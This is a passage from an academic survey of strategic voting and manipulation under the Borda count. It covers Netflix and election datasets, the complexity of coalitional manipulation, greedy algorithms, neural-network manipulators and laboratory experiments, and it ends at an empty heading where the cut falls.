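Mattei and colleagues measured coalition sizes on a much larger scale, using ratings that Netflix had published for a competition to improve its recommendations. The data contain about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,189 customers for 17,770 films. They divided the films at random into ten groups and examined every set of three within each group. A customer counted as a voter if they gave each of the three films a different rating, and a set counted as an election if it had at least 350 such voters. This produced 14 million elections.

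The manipulation test used 296,553 of these elections, with 992 voters on average. In each one, strategic voters were added one at a time until a chosen losing film won. Each new voter put this film first and the other two in reverse order of their current scores. In 99% of the elections, a film d points behind the winner needed d/2 + 1 new voters, with d/2 rounded down. This is expected because a new ballot can give the chosen film two points and the winner none.

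Mattei and colleagues conclude that "very small coalitions" can elect second-placed candidates, but their test adds new voters, whereas in coalitional manipulation existing voters change their ballots. With three candidates, a new voter can narrow the gap between the runner-up and the winner by two points. An existing voter can narrow it by only one, and those who already rank the runner-up first and the winner last can't narrow it at all. It therefore takes about twice as many existing voters as newcomers to elect the runner-up, and there may not be enough of them.

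The third-placed film sometimes needed more newcomers than this formula gives, because each newcomer had to give a point to one of the other two films. In these cases the runner-up was 306 points behind the winner on average and needed 154 newcomers. The third film was 873 points behind, and the study reports that it needed 572. The condition on "room" given earlier implies that about 480 would be enough if they divided their second places well between the other two films. The published figure is close to the 568 needed if every newcomer put the runner-up second, so it may overstate how many the third film needed.

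The average lead of 306 points is also far larger than impartial culture predicts. Under that model, the winner's lead would average about 115 points even in the largest electorate tested, which had 18,269 voters.

### American elections and Netflix films

Durand introduced two collections in 2023 that let researchers compare political elections with film ratings. The first consists of 162 American instant-runoff elections for offices such as mayor, sheriff and city councillor. The votes had been collected by FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked ballots. The second consists of 2,243 profiles from the Netflix data. To build each profile, Durand started with the film that had the most ratings, then repeatedly added the film that left the most people who had rated every film in the set. He then removed those films and started again.

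Many of the American ballots rank only some of the candidates, typically because voters could list no more than three. Durand placed the missing candidates below the listed ones in random order, and he also randomly ordered films with the same rating. To reduce the effect of chance, he generated 62 versions of each American election and five of each Netflix profile.

The table compares these collections with the 168 votes in the thesis.

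| | American elections | Netflix films | Votes in the thesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 3–11 | 3–11 | 3–14 |
| Condorcet winner exists | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |
| Resistant Condorcet winner exists | 41% | 7% | 16% |
| Majority favourite exists | 37% | 5% | 13% |
| Borda's manipulability rate | roughly 59% or more | roughly 93% or more | close to 90% or more |

The minimum rates for the first two collections come from comparing Borda with Black's rule. A Condorcet rule can't be manipulated when there is a resistant Condorcet winner, so its rate can be at most 59% in the American elections and 93% on Netflix. Black's rule came close to these limits in both. Borda is manipulable whenever Black's rule is, so its rates are at least as high as those of Black's rule.

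Only four rules, approval, range, Coombs and STAR, exceeded the limit in both collections. STAR is a version of range voting that ends with a runoff between the two highest scorers. Borda isn't one of these four rules, so its rate must be very close to the limit in at least one collection. Instant-runoff voting had a rate below 10% in both.

In both collections, coalitions could manipulate Borda just as often when they were limited to the crude strategy. They often had many challengers to choose from. In Netflix profiles with eleven films, a coalition could elect about eight of the ten losing films on average under Borda, compared with 0.3 under instant-runoff voting.

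### Do majority favourites explain the lower political rates?

Most rules could be manipulated much less often in the American elections than in the Netflix profiles. For plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Condorcet rules, much of this difference is due to majority favourites, candidates whom more than half of the voters rank first. These rules cannot be manipulated when there is a majority favourite, as there is in 37% of the American profiles but only 5% of the Netflix ones.

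Borda doesn't guarantee the same protection. As shown earlier, a majority favourite is certain to be safe only above two thirds of the first places with three candidates, or 80% with five, because all of the favourite's supporters may put the same rival second. If they instead rank the other candidates at random, that rival gets far fewer points from them. Suppose that a favourite has a share p of the first places and that everyone else joins the coalition. The favourite then wins if

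p > 2(m − 1)/(3m − 2)

If a majority favourite's supporters have no common second choice, the favourite needs about 57% support to be safe under Borda with three candidates, 62% with five and 64% with ten. A favourite with 65% support is therefore safe in all three cases, but may lose if the supporters share a second choice.

Majority favourites can help explain Borda's lower rate in the political data, but only when they have a large enough lead or their supporters disagree about second place. In the thesis, 16% of the profiles had a resistant Condorcet winner and 13% had a majority favourite, but only about 10% were safe under Borda, so some majority favourites must have been vulnerable.

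Majority favourites can also be rare in politics. *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, a web page with results for 1,128 Scottish elections, counts only 13 in which a candidate won a majority of first-place votes. These elections filled several seats, and the larger parties often nominated more than one candidate, which split their first-place votes. The rates from the American collection may therefore be a poor guide to elections where support is more evenly divided.

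### What happens as candidates are added

In 2026, Durand reanalysed both collections with improved software. The new version covers five more rules and has better algorithms for five others, including Baldwin and Nanson. For almost every rule, it could now classify nearly all of the profiles as manipulable or not.

In the Netflix data, Borda and Black's rule are manipulable at about the same rate with three candidates, and Borda does progressively worse as more are added. The perturbed culture model predicts this pattern. Averaged over all numbers of candidates, however, Borda's rate can't be much more than seven percentage points higher, because Black's rule is already manipulable in almost all of the 93% of profiles without a resistant Condorcet winner.

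The result for three candidates differs from that in the German surveys, where adding a Condorcet check to Borda removed about two-fifths of the manipulable elections. This may be because a politician's supporters often agree on a second choice, such as a colleague from the same party. That agreement can leave a majority favourite vulnerable to strategic voting under Borda but not under Black's rule. Film audiences may have less reason to agree on a second choice.

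The other rules also change places as the number of films increases:

- Instant-runoff voting stays below 12% throughout.
- The two-round runoff has the same rate as instant-runoff voting with three films, but becomes more manipulable than minimax at seven or eight. The model predicts that they will be level at nine.
- Plurality, minimax and Baldwin start with similar rates. Minimax then does best of the three and plurality worst, and plurality eventually falls behind Black's rule.

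There is less evidence for the largest fields, since only 72 of the original Netflix profiles have eleven films.

The rules came in a similar order in the two collections, though the rates differed greatly. For elections with five candidates, Durand found that both orders closely matched the one predicted by the thresholds given earlier. He also reports that the more varied data in PrefLib support the findings.

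The model predicts the manipulability of some rules poorly. Coombs is more manipulable in the data than its threshold suggests. Bucklin's rule, which elects the candidate with the best median rank, is more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less manipulable than predicted with more than three. Anti-plurality is less manipulable than predicted when there are few candidates. Its manipulability rate is also almost identical to that of the Kim–Roush rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with more than an average share of last places, although the two rules have different thresholds.

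Durand attributes these errors to how perturbed culture models the lower places. Its distribution of last places is unrealistic, which matters most for rules that count them. Bucklin has a related problem, because the extra weight on one ranking favours a different candidate at each place. Borda also uses every place, but its position in the order agrees well with the prediction.

### Are these rankings a fair test of Borda?

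None of the American voters in Durand's collection voted under Borda, and using it could have changed both the candidates and the ballots. Parties might have put forward more candidates, since similar candidates can help each other under Borda. Voters might also have thought harder about their lower rankings, because every place affects the Borda scores. Under instant-runoff voting, a voter whose first choice reaches the final round loses nothing by leaving the rest of the ballot blank.

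One advantage of instant-runoff ballots as evidence is that burying never works under that rule, so voters have no reason to misreport their lower rankings this way. *Towards less manipulable voting systems* also cites experiments by Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010) in which people seemed to vote sincerely under instant-runoff voting because a strategic ballot was hard to work out.

Completing short ballots at random can bias Borda's rate in either direction. Suppose that many of the winner's supporters list nobody else but would put the same rival second. Random completion spreads their second places among the other candidates, which exaggerates the winner's lead and makes the election look safer. However, a voter who listed neither the winner nor the challenger may have no preference between them. Random completion ranks the challenger higher half of the time, and the voter then counts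 as a possible manipulator, which makes the coalition too large.

The Netflix profiles have the same problem. Anyone who rates eleven films on a five-star scale must rate some of them equally, so part of every such ranking is random. Mattei and colleagues avoided this by including only customers who gave all the films different ratings, but they acknowledge that this creates a selection bias. It favours sets of films that many people find easy to tell apart, such as a classic and a film that almost everyone considers bad.

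Another approach is to keep short ballots as they are. *Studying RCV methods with real election data* does this when testing strategic voting in 347 American, 325 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections. In some tests, the challenger's supporters bury the winner by leaving them off the ballot. In others, they fill in the missing places and put the winner last. The study also checks whether the original winner could regain the seat if their own supporters used the same tactic, a possibility that the usual manipulability rate ignores.

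Unlike politicians, films don't campaign, form parties or withdraw in favour of one another, and customers rate them one at a time without trying to choose a winner. Durand's selection method also favours films that many people have seen. If these are mostly well liked, their ratings will be closer together than candidates' levels of support in a typical election, which would help explain why so few of them are majority favourites. The Netflix rates are therefore more useful for comparing voting rules than for estimating how often a Borda election for public office would be manipulable.

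However, the film ratings are probably better evidence of sincere preferences than the political ballots. Netflix customers got better recommendations if they rated films honestly, and they had no winner to influence. The thesis also includes ratings from a French comics website that requires a written comment with each rating, which makes dishonest ratings more work. At the 2012 conference, participants knew that the organisers would test their ballots under several rules but not which rule would decide the prize, so they couldn't tailor their votes to it.

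Researchers have to assume that ballots in political elections are sincere. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007), by Regenwetter and colleagues, describes the ballots from four later American Psychological Association elections as "likely sincere", but Smith is certain that voters in Tideman's 87 elections voted strategically. The thesis acknowledges that nobody can tell from a ballot whether it was sincere.

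Strategic voting in the original election can make Borda look safer than it is. Suppose 48 of 100 voters sincerely rank A first, and five others prefer C > A > B but vote A > C > B because they think C can't win. The recorded ballots then show A as a majority favourite with 53 first places. They also give A five more points than sincere ballots would, while B's score stays the same, so a coalition trying to elect B appears to need five more points than it really does.

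## What manipulators must know and compute

The manipulability rates given so far include every election in which suitable ballots exist, even if no voter could have found them in time. To manipulate a real election, voters need to know something about the other ballots and work out how to respond. A group also needs the right number of people to follow the plan. Under Borda, the calculation is rarely hard, but coordinating the group can be.

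### One voter's best ballot

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that a single voter can quickly find out whether any ballot would elect a given candidate. For Borda, their greedy method works like this:

1. Add up the Borda scores from all the other ballots.
2. Choose a candidate x to elect, and rank x first.
3. Rank the rest in reverse order of their scores, with the strongest rival last.
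4. If x still doesn't win, no ballot can elect x.

The method works because, on a successful ballot, swapping a strong rival with a weaker one ranked below it never hurts x. The swap lowers the strong rival's score. The weaker rival gets the points that the strong one used to get, but still ends up no higher than the strong one did before the swap.

In the earlier two-voter example, the other ballot gave B 3 points, C 2, A 1 and D none. To elect A, the method produces A > D > C > B, the ballot that worked. To find the best possible result, a voter tries each candidate they prefer to the sincere winner, starting with their favourite. With ten candidates, the voter tests at most nine of the 3.6 million possible rankings. The voter needs only the score totals, not the individual ballots.

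### Why the problem is harder for a group

A group has to divide the middle places among the rivals without letting any of them overtake its own candidate. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, even for two manipulators. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

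The proof turns a number puzzle already known to be hard into an election. Given n whole numbers that add up to n(n + 1), the puzzle is to write the numbers from 1 to n in two orders so that adding them position by position produces the given numbers. For example, if the given numbers are 3, 4 and 5, the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work.

The corresponding election has six candidates and two manipulators, who win ties. One rival is so strong that both manipulators must put it last, and another is so weak that it can safely take second place on both ballots. The other three rivals can receive at most 3, 4 and 5 points without overtaking the manipulators' candidate. Each manipulator has to give these three rivals 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. These points total 12 over the two ballots, exactly as many as the three rivals can take, so the manipulators succeed only if they solve the puzzle.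 They can do this by trial and error for three rivals, but there are far too many orders to try when there are hundreds.

Researchers have not fully settled which combinations of manipulators and other voters make manipulation computationally hard. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) leaves the problem open for more than two manipulators and conjectures that its difficulty depends on the manipulators' total voting weight relative to that of the other voters.

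### What the hardness proof protects against

The proof concerns the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. With three candidates, every manipulator ranks x first and has only two ballots to choose from, so a group of c voters has c + 1 combinations to check. With four candidates, six ballots put x first. A group of 100 has about 97 million combinations, which a computer can still check.

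Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in 2008 that, even with many candidates, a simple method never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum. In this method, which Davies and colleagues call Reverse, each manipulator in turn applies the single-voter method to the scores so far. A group that can recruit one extra member therefore doesn't have to solve the hard problem.

Computational hardness is also a poor guide to which rules voters can manipulate most often. Minimax and Borda are both NP-hard for two manipulators to manipulate, but in the German surveys coalitions could change the result of 15% of minimax elections and 38% of Borda elections. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proves that groups of any size can quickly compute a manipulation of Schulze's rule, which compares chains of head-to-head wins. But the rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there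 is one, so manipulators still can't defeat a resistant Condorcet winner.

### Greedy methods for groups

Davies and colleagues designed two other methods for finding small manipulating groups and compared them with Reverse. In one of their examples, two voters have submitted C > A > B > D and B > C > A > D. Additional voters want to elect D, and D wins ties. One manipulator isn't enough, because D would have 3 points and B already has 4. Reverse adds these ballots:

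| Ballot added | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| D > A > B > C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D > A > B > C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D > C > B > A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

After two ballots A is still a point ahead of D, so Reverse needs a third.

The method called Largest Fit fixes the number of manipulators in advance and pools their points. With two manipulators, D gets 3 points twice, for a total of 6. That leaves two 2s, two 1s and two 0s. Largest Fit hands these out from the largest down, each time to the rival with the lowest total who hasn't yet received a score from both ballots:

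1. A has 3 points and receives a 2, which makes 5.
2. B has 4 points and receives the other 2, which makes 6.
3. A and C have 5 points each and receive a 1 each, which makes 6.
4. B and C receive the 0s.

All four candidates finish on 6 points, and D wins the tie. Largest Fit hasn't yet assigned the points to particular ballots, but Davies and colleagues prove that valid ballots with the same totals always exist. In this example, D > B > A > C and D > A > C > B produce those totals.

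Largest Fit can also need dozens more manipulators than Reverse. Suppose 720 voters all rank A > B > C > D. Reverse elects D with 720 manipulators, who all vote D > C > B > A. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2010) proves that Largest Fit needs at least 757. Once B and C have equal totals, Largest Fit splits the remaining second places evenly between them, although C has fewer scores still to come and so needs larger ones.

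Their other method, Average Fit, corrects this. It divides the points each rival can still take by the number of scores that rival has yet to receive, then assigns the largest remaining score that fits to the rival with the highest average.

The researchers tested all three methods on random elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 other voters. Half came from impartial culture and half from an "urn" model in which voters tend to copy one another, so the second voter has a 50% chance of sharing the first voter's ranking. The table shows how often each method found the smallest possible group.

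| Method | Impartial culture | Urn model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | over 99% |

Reverse did worse as the number of candidates grew. Under impartial culture, it was optimal in 94% of elections with four candidates and 66% of those with 128, while Average Fit fell only from 100% to 98%. The researchers couldn't establish the true minimum for 177 of the 32,679 impartial-culture elections and left these out, but Average Fit's success rate would still be 98% if it had failed in all of them. Average Fit also never needed more manipulators than Reverse, so when it failed, it used at most one manipulator more than the minimum.

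Most groups wouldn't need such a program, since one simple instruction was enough in almost all the manipulable survey elections. Computational hardness therefore protects Borda only in unusual cases, where there are many candidates and the group has only just enough members to succeed.

### How much do manipulators need to know?

All these methods require the score totals from the other voters. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, give a realistic case in which a voter has that information. If the members of a hiring committee announce their rankings in turn, the last one to speak knows everyone else's ranking.

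Voters also need to know which rule will be used. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that a chair could discourage strategic voting by choosing one of several reasonable rules beforehand and keeping the choice secret until after the vote. How well this deters burying depends on the possible rules. If the chair has chosen either Borda or plurality, a voter risks nothing by burying a rival in a way that would succeed under Borda, because plurality ignores everything below first place. If the alternative is instant-runoff voting, burying can backfire, because once the voter's favourite is eliminated, the ballot may count for someone the voter likes even less than the rival.

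Some groups can manipulate without knowing anything about the other votes. As shown earlier, 58 of 100 voters can guarantee that A wins by ranking A first and dividing their second places evenly between B and C. If all 58 sincerely vote A > B > C instead, A could lose, because they give A 116 points and B 58, and the other voters could give B another 84.

This plan is obvious as Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) define the term in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, because the group can recognise it just by comparing the results that each set of ballots leaves possible. They prove that, with at least three voters and three candidates, such plans exist under every rule that always elects a majority favourite, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three candidates. In that case a majority is at least three of the four voters, which is above the two-thirds share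 that guarantees a favourite's win under Borda. Borda therefore always elects a majority favourite there, and they prove that no group has an obvious manipulation under Borda in that case.

### Training neural networks to manipulate

Most voters have only partial information about how others will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied what a single voter could achieve with the kind of information a poll might provide. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks came in 26 sizes, from one layer of four units to three layers of up to 512 units.

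The study covers Borda, plurality, instant-runoff voting, minimax, Nanson, Black's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Split Cycle discards the narrowest head-to-head win in every majority cycle and elects a candidate who is then unbeaten. Stable Voting refines Split Cycle by choosing among its winners when there are several.

Each network received the manipulator's own utility for every candidate and one of six kinds of information about the sincere votes:

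- the number of first places each candidate has
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each head-to-head comparison
- the margin of each head-to-head comparison
- the order of these margins by size
- the candidate or candidates who would win

The network then gave a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six candidates). For each training election, the researchers had worked out which rankings gave the manipulator the best achievable result, and the training rewarded the network for putting its probability on any of these. Sincere voting was allowed and was often among the best options. In the tests, the network submitted the ranking it gave the highest probability.

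The measure of success was the gain from that ballot, as a share of the largest difference in utility between any two candidates:

profit = (expected utility with the chosen ballot − expected utility with the sincere ballot) / (utility of the favourite − utility of the least favourite)

The utilities are expected values because a lottery breaks ties. Suppose a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and changes the winner from the last to the second. The profit is the gain of 0.5 divided by the 0.8 gap between the voter's best and worst candidates, or about 0.63. One ballot usually doesn't change the winner, so the average profit was below 0.1 even for a manipulator who knew every vote and always chose the best ballot. A negative average means the network would have done better by voting sincerely.

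| Rule | Ideal manipulator | Networks with partial information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | Profitable | Profitable, even with only the head-to-head winners |
| Instant-runoff voting | Profitable, more so than minimax or Split Cycle | Little profit; 30–40% of the ideal profit with only the sincere winners |
| Minimax, Split Cycle | Less profitable than instant-runoff voting | Little profit; negative or barely positive with only the sincere winners |

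The researchers drew their elections from three random models. Gains from manipulation were largest when each voter's utilities were independent and uniformly random, which produces the rankings of impartial culture. They were smaller under the Mallows model, in which rankings cluster around a central one, and smallest in a two-issue spatial model, where even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

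### Why Borda is exploitable with so little information

A voter who knows the head-to-head margins and the number of voters has enough information to manipulate a Borda election. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of their head-to-head vote totals, so the voter can calculate every score, subtract the points from their own ballot and apply the greedy method. A list of head-to-head winners gives only a rough idea of who is ahead. Under Borda and Black's rule, the networks gained noticeably from knowing the margins as well as the winners, but they did not under the other rules.

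Under instant-runoff voting, a manipulator needs to know more than the margins. Suppose one voter ranks A > B > C and another ranks C > B > A. If they are replaced by voters who rank B > A > C and C > A > B, all the margins and Borda scores stay the same, because each pair of ballots gives every candidate 2 points and leaves every head-to-head contest tied. But A has lost a first place and B has gained one, which can change who is eliminated first. First-place totals alone aren't enough either, because they don't show where votes will go after an elimination. A voter with only one of these summaries often can't tell when a push-over or a compromise would work, though a fully informed voter can.

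Minimax and Split Cycle depend only on the margins, so a voter who knows the margins lacks no relevant information. These methods still resist manipulation by that voter because a single voter has less to gain under them. If there is a sincere Condorcet winner, the manipulator must create a tie or a majority cycle. Holliday and colleagues conclude that chances to do this are rare and hard to learn to exploit.

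With six candidates, first-place totals were almost useless for manipulating any rule except plurality, and only barely useful under Borda. Adding candidates also increased the gain from ideal manipulation, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain. Computational hardness didn't predict which rules the networks could exploit. They learned to manipulate Nanson's rule in two of the three random models, although it is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow.

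A network's success shows that the information was sufficient, but a better method might succeed where a network fails. The networks also practised on large numbers of solved elections, which no human voter does. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that isolates the calculation by giving a language model all the other ballots. The test counts how often the model finds a profitable ballot under Borda and four other rules, and how often it votes insincerely when there is nothing to gain.

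### Too many or too few followers

A voter who knows which insincere ballot to cast may also need to know how many others will cast it. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) studies voters who share the same ranking and consider the same insincere ballot, while everyone else votes sincerely. It calls the ballot safe if the result can't be worse for them than under sincere voting, however many of them use it.

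In one Borda example, 94 voters choose between A, B and C. With sincere ballots, B wins with 99 points, ahead of A with 96 and C with 87. The 17 voters who rank A > B > C could bury B by voting A > C > B. Each one who does so moves a point from B to C.

| Number who bury B | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 96 | 97–99 | 87–89 | B |
| 3 | 96 | 96 | 90 | Tie between A and B |
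| 4–8 | 96 | 91–95 | 91–95 | A |
| 9 | 96 | 90 | 96 | Tie between A and C |
| 10–17 | 96 | 82–89 | 97–104 | C |

If too many of them join in, they elect their last choice. If the 17 don't coordinate and each decides by tossing a coin, A wins outright about 49% of the time and C about 31%, with a tie in nearly all the remaining cases.

In a three-candidate election, A's supporters can safely bury B if C would stay behind A even after gaining a point from each of them. This was true in the earlier example with 49 A supporters. But with 94 voters, C could rise from 87 points to 104 and overtake A.

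A strategic vote can also backfire if too few followers join in. Slinko and White give an example with 41 voters and five candidates, in which C wins with 110 points, followed by E with 109 and B with 102. Some voters rank A > B > C > D > E and consider voting B > A > D > C > E to elect B. Each such ballot takes a point from C and gives one to B. If between two and six of them do it, both C and B have fewer points than E, so E, their last choice, wins. If at least eight do it, B wins.

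Voters whose last choice is winning don't face this risk, because they can't make the result worse for themselves. In the 94-voter election, these are the voters who rank A > C > B. C beats B if at least 13 of them vote C > A > B, and they lose nothing if fewer do. Slinko and White prove that every rule covered by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, except a dictatorship, has some profile in which a single voter can change the result with a safe insincere ballot. But a ballot that is safe in this sense may still backfire if voters with other preferences also vote strategically.

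## Laboratory experiments with Borda voting

A voter who knows the other ballots can quickly work out the best reply under Borda, but people don't always do so. Researchers can't tell from recorded ballots how often they do, so they run experiments in which they assign the preferences themselves. They pay each participant an amount that depends on which candidate wins, so they know that person's sincere ballot and can see who departs from it and how.

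### A committee with one well-informed voter

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, put 144 people, almost all of them students, into committees of three to choose among four options. Each committee had these preferences:

- the informed voter ranked A > B > C > D
- one uninformed voter ranked B > A > C > D
- the other uninformed voter ranked C > B > A > D

Sincere ballots elect B with 7 points, ahead of A with 6, C with 5 and D with none. The informed voter can elect A by voting A > D > C > B, which gives A 6 points and B and C 5 each. This voter earned 14 "thalers" if A won, 9 for B, 3 for C and nothing for D. A thaler was worth 30 cents, so a successful manipulation earned the voter an extra €1.50.

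The informed voter knew the other two voters' preferences, while those two knew only their own. In half of the sessions all three voted at once, and in the other half the informed voter saw the other two ballots before voting. Everyone played each role once and learned the results only at the end.

Kube and Puppe also varied the other members' payments. In one version all three members earned the same if A won, and in the other they earned the same if B won. The table covers the 36 informed decisions in each condition. The shares of insincere ballots are calculated from the published totals. The last column gives manipulations as a share of the opportunities.

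| The informed voter knew the others' | Equal payments if | Insincere ballots | Manipulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences | A wins | 72% | 11% |
| Preferences | B wins | 81% | 17% |
| Preferences and ballots | A wins | 58% | 50% |
| Preferences and ballots | B wins | 64% | 52% |

For voters who knew only the preferences, a ballot counts as a manipulation if it would have elected A when the other two voters voted sincerely. Voters who saw the actual ballots could improve the result in only 47 of 72 cases, because the other two had not always voted sincerely. They improved it in 24 of those 47.

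Seeing the ballots made manipulation more than three times as common, although it made insincere voting less common. When informed voters had to guess the other ballots, 47% ranked B first, the opposite of burying it. If the others vote sincerely, the ballot B > A > C > D makes B win by 8 points to 5 instead of 7 to 6, so one unexpected ballot is less likely to elect C. Kube and Puppe call this "satisficing", because the voter secures an acceptable result instead of trying for the best one.

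Concern for the others' payments made little difference. If voters disliked inequality, they should have manipulated less when B's victory paid everyone equally. Voters instead manipulated slightly more in that case, by 6 percentage points without the ballots and 2 with them, though neither difference is statistically significant. With so few decisions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The design also can't rule out that some sincere voters were unwilling to take money from the other two.

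About a quarter of the uninformed voters were also insincere, although they had nothing to base a strategy on. To find out whether they were defending themselves against a better-informed voter, Kube and Puppe ran 32 more committees in which everyone knew that nobody had extra information. Voters in the two roles that had been uninformed in the main experiment were insincere just as often, so self-defence wasn't the reason. Some seem to have felt that they ought to do more in an experiment than report their preferences. In the previously informed role, 81% now voted sincerely, compared with 31% in the main experiment.

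### Groups in which everyone can vote strategically

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues counted strategic ballots in 96 Borda elections in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996), before Kube and Puppe ran what they believed was the first experimental test of strategic behaviour under Borda. Kube and Puppe's study was new in giving one voter an advantage and in separating knowledge of preferences from knowledge of ballots.

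Forsythe and colleagues used groups of 14 and showed everyone the full table of payments. Four voters ranked Orange > Green > Blue and four ranked Green > Orange > Blue. The other six preferred Blue and earned the same if either rival won. Blue can't win if everyone votes sincerely, because it gets 12 points while Orange and Green share 30. But Orange and Green supporters can each gain by burying the other group's candidate. If two from each group do this, Blue wins by 16 points to 13 each, provided that Blue's supporters split their second places evenly.

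Most Orange and Green supporters avoided this trap. In the sessions without opinion polls, 72% of their ballots were sincere, 19% buried the rival and 7% compromised. With a poll before each election, the shares were 76%, 14% and 8%. They buried the rival more often after Blue had trailed in a poll or election, so they apparently took the danger into account. Blue still won about 10% of the elections, counting a tie as part of a win, and could not have won any of them if all the ballots had been sincere.

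Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, found much more insincere voting in groups of seven with four candidates:

- 2 voters ranked A > D > C > B
- 3 voters ranked B > D > C > A
- 2 voters ranked C > D > A > B

D is the Condorcet winner and would win the Borda count with 14 points if everyone voted sincerely, ahead of C with 11. In half of the sessions, participants knew everyone's preferences. In the other half, they knew only their own and the results of earlier elections. Sincere ballots made up 42% of the total with full information and 47% without it. Between 22% and 24% of ballots kept the favourite first but gave points to the voter's last choice, which Granic counts as burying. Another 19% to 25% moved the favourite down to second place to help another candidate.

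Of the 112 participants who voted under Borda, 60 used both tactics, putting D last in some elections and first in others, depending on which candidates had been doing well. Only six voted sincerely in more than 20 of their 24 elections. Many of the insincere ballots cancelled out, and D won 73% of the elections with full information and 72% without it. Sincere voting would have elected D every time, so insincere ballots changed the result in more than a quarter of the elections. The damage was usually limited, because B, the candidate whom four of the seven voters liked least, won only 7% to 9% of elections.

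### Is insincere voting more common under Borda than under other rules?

Three of the experiments compared Borda with plurality and approval voting, and they don't agree on the order. In the study by Forsythe and colleagues, the Orange and Green supporters cast these shares of insincere ballots:

| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 40% | 38% |
| Borda | 28% | 24% |
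| Approval | 13% | 7% |

In Granic's experiment, too, approval voting had the fewest insincere ballots, 13% with full information and 4% without it. The figures for approval voting are low partly because of how sincerity is defined. Approving only a favourite and approving a second choice as well both count as sincere, so a voter can switch between them for strategic reasons without casting an insincere ballot.

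Under plurality, the four voters who wanted to stop B learned to abandon their favourites. In the last two elections of each series, 84% of their votes were insincere when they knew everyone's preferences, and 40% when they did not. Under Borda, the overall rates were 58% and 54%. Knowing the others' preferences mattered less under Borda, probably because the sincere ballots already gave D, everyone's second choice, enough points to look like a strong candidate. Under plurality, D won only 9% of elections when voters did not know each other's preferences.

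Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, reports a different order. Her participants voted sincerely most often under plurality, less often under approval, and least often under Borda. They also found the best reply to the other voters' expected behaviour most often under plurality. Under Borda, they frequently voted insincerely without finding the best reply.

These results are compatible, because insincere voting under plurality depends on whether a voter's favourite has a chance of winning. Granic and Forsythe and colleagues designed elections in which a majority had to unite behind one candidate to avoid its worst result, so many voters had a strong reason to compromise. As Bassi notes, the best plurality vote can be the sincere one. Sophisticated and naive voters then cast the same ballot.

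### How many people find the best ballot?

In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024), each of 104 participants in Quebec saw the ballots of three computerised voters before casting the fourth. They voted twice in a row on each of six sets of ballots, under both Borda and instant-runoff voting. The candidates were worth $40, $30, $20 and, when there were four, $10. Participants had to pass a test on each rule before they could vote, so their mistakes were not due to misunderstanding how the count worked.

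Participants always preferred A to B, B to C and C to D. The table shows how often they cast the best Borda ballot on their first attempt.

| What the best ballot required | Candidates | Found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting sincerely | 3 | 55% |
| Raising B to first place | 3 | 52% |
| Putting B last | 3 | 48% |
| Raising B to first place and keeping D last | 4 | 63% |
| Raising B to first place and putting C last | 4 | 41% |
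| Lowering B by exactly one place | 4 | 37% |

In the last task, a participant can bury B too far. The computer ballots were B > A > D > C, C > D > A > B and D > B > A > C. A sincere ballot ties A and B at 7 points. Voting A > C > B > D elects A by 7 points to 6, but the cruder A > C > D > B, which puts B last, raises D to 7 and ties the participant's first choice, A, with their last choice, D.

Overall, 49% of the first Borda ballots were optimal, almost exactly the rate at which Kube and Puppe's participants used their opportunities when they could see the other ballots. Where the optimal ballot was insincere, only about 11% of participants voted sincerely, and roughly 40% cast a ballot that was neither sincere nor optimal. This agrees with Bassi's finding and means that the rate of insincere voting is a poor measure of successful strategy.

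Many of these people used simpler rules of thumb, such as swapping the top two candidates whether or not this helped, or copying the general order of the computerised ballots. In the three-candidate burying task, both rules produce the ballot B > A > C, which 31% of participants cast. This elected B for certain and paid $30. A sincere ballot would have tied A and B, for an average of $35, and burying would have paid $40. Kube and Puppe explained similar ballots as a precaution against unpredictable voters, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because the other ballots were predictable.

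Under instant-runoff voting, only 35% of first ballots were optimal, even though a random choice was more likely to be optimal than under Borda (about 19% compared with 12%). People who found the best ballot also seemed less sure of it. When given the same election again, 61% of them repeated their choice, compared with 92% under Borda. Borda voters improved slightly with practice, reaching 54% at the second attempt, and did better if they had stronger numeracy skills or spent longer on the decision. Instant-runoff voters showed no clear improvement.

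### Many opportunities, few manipulations

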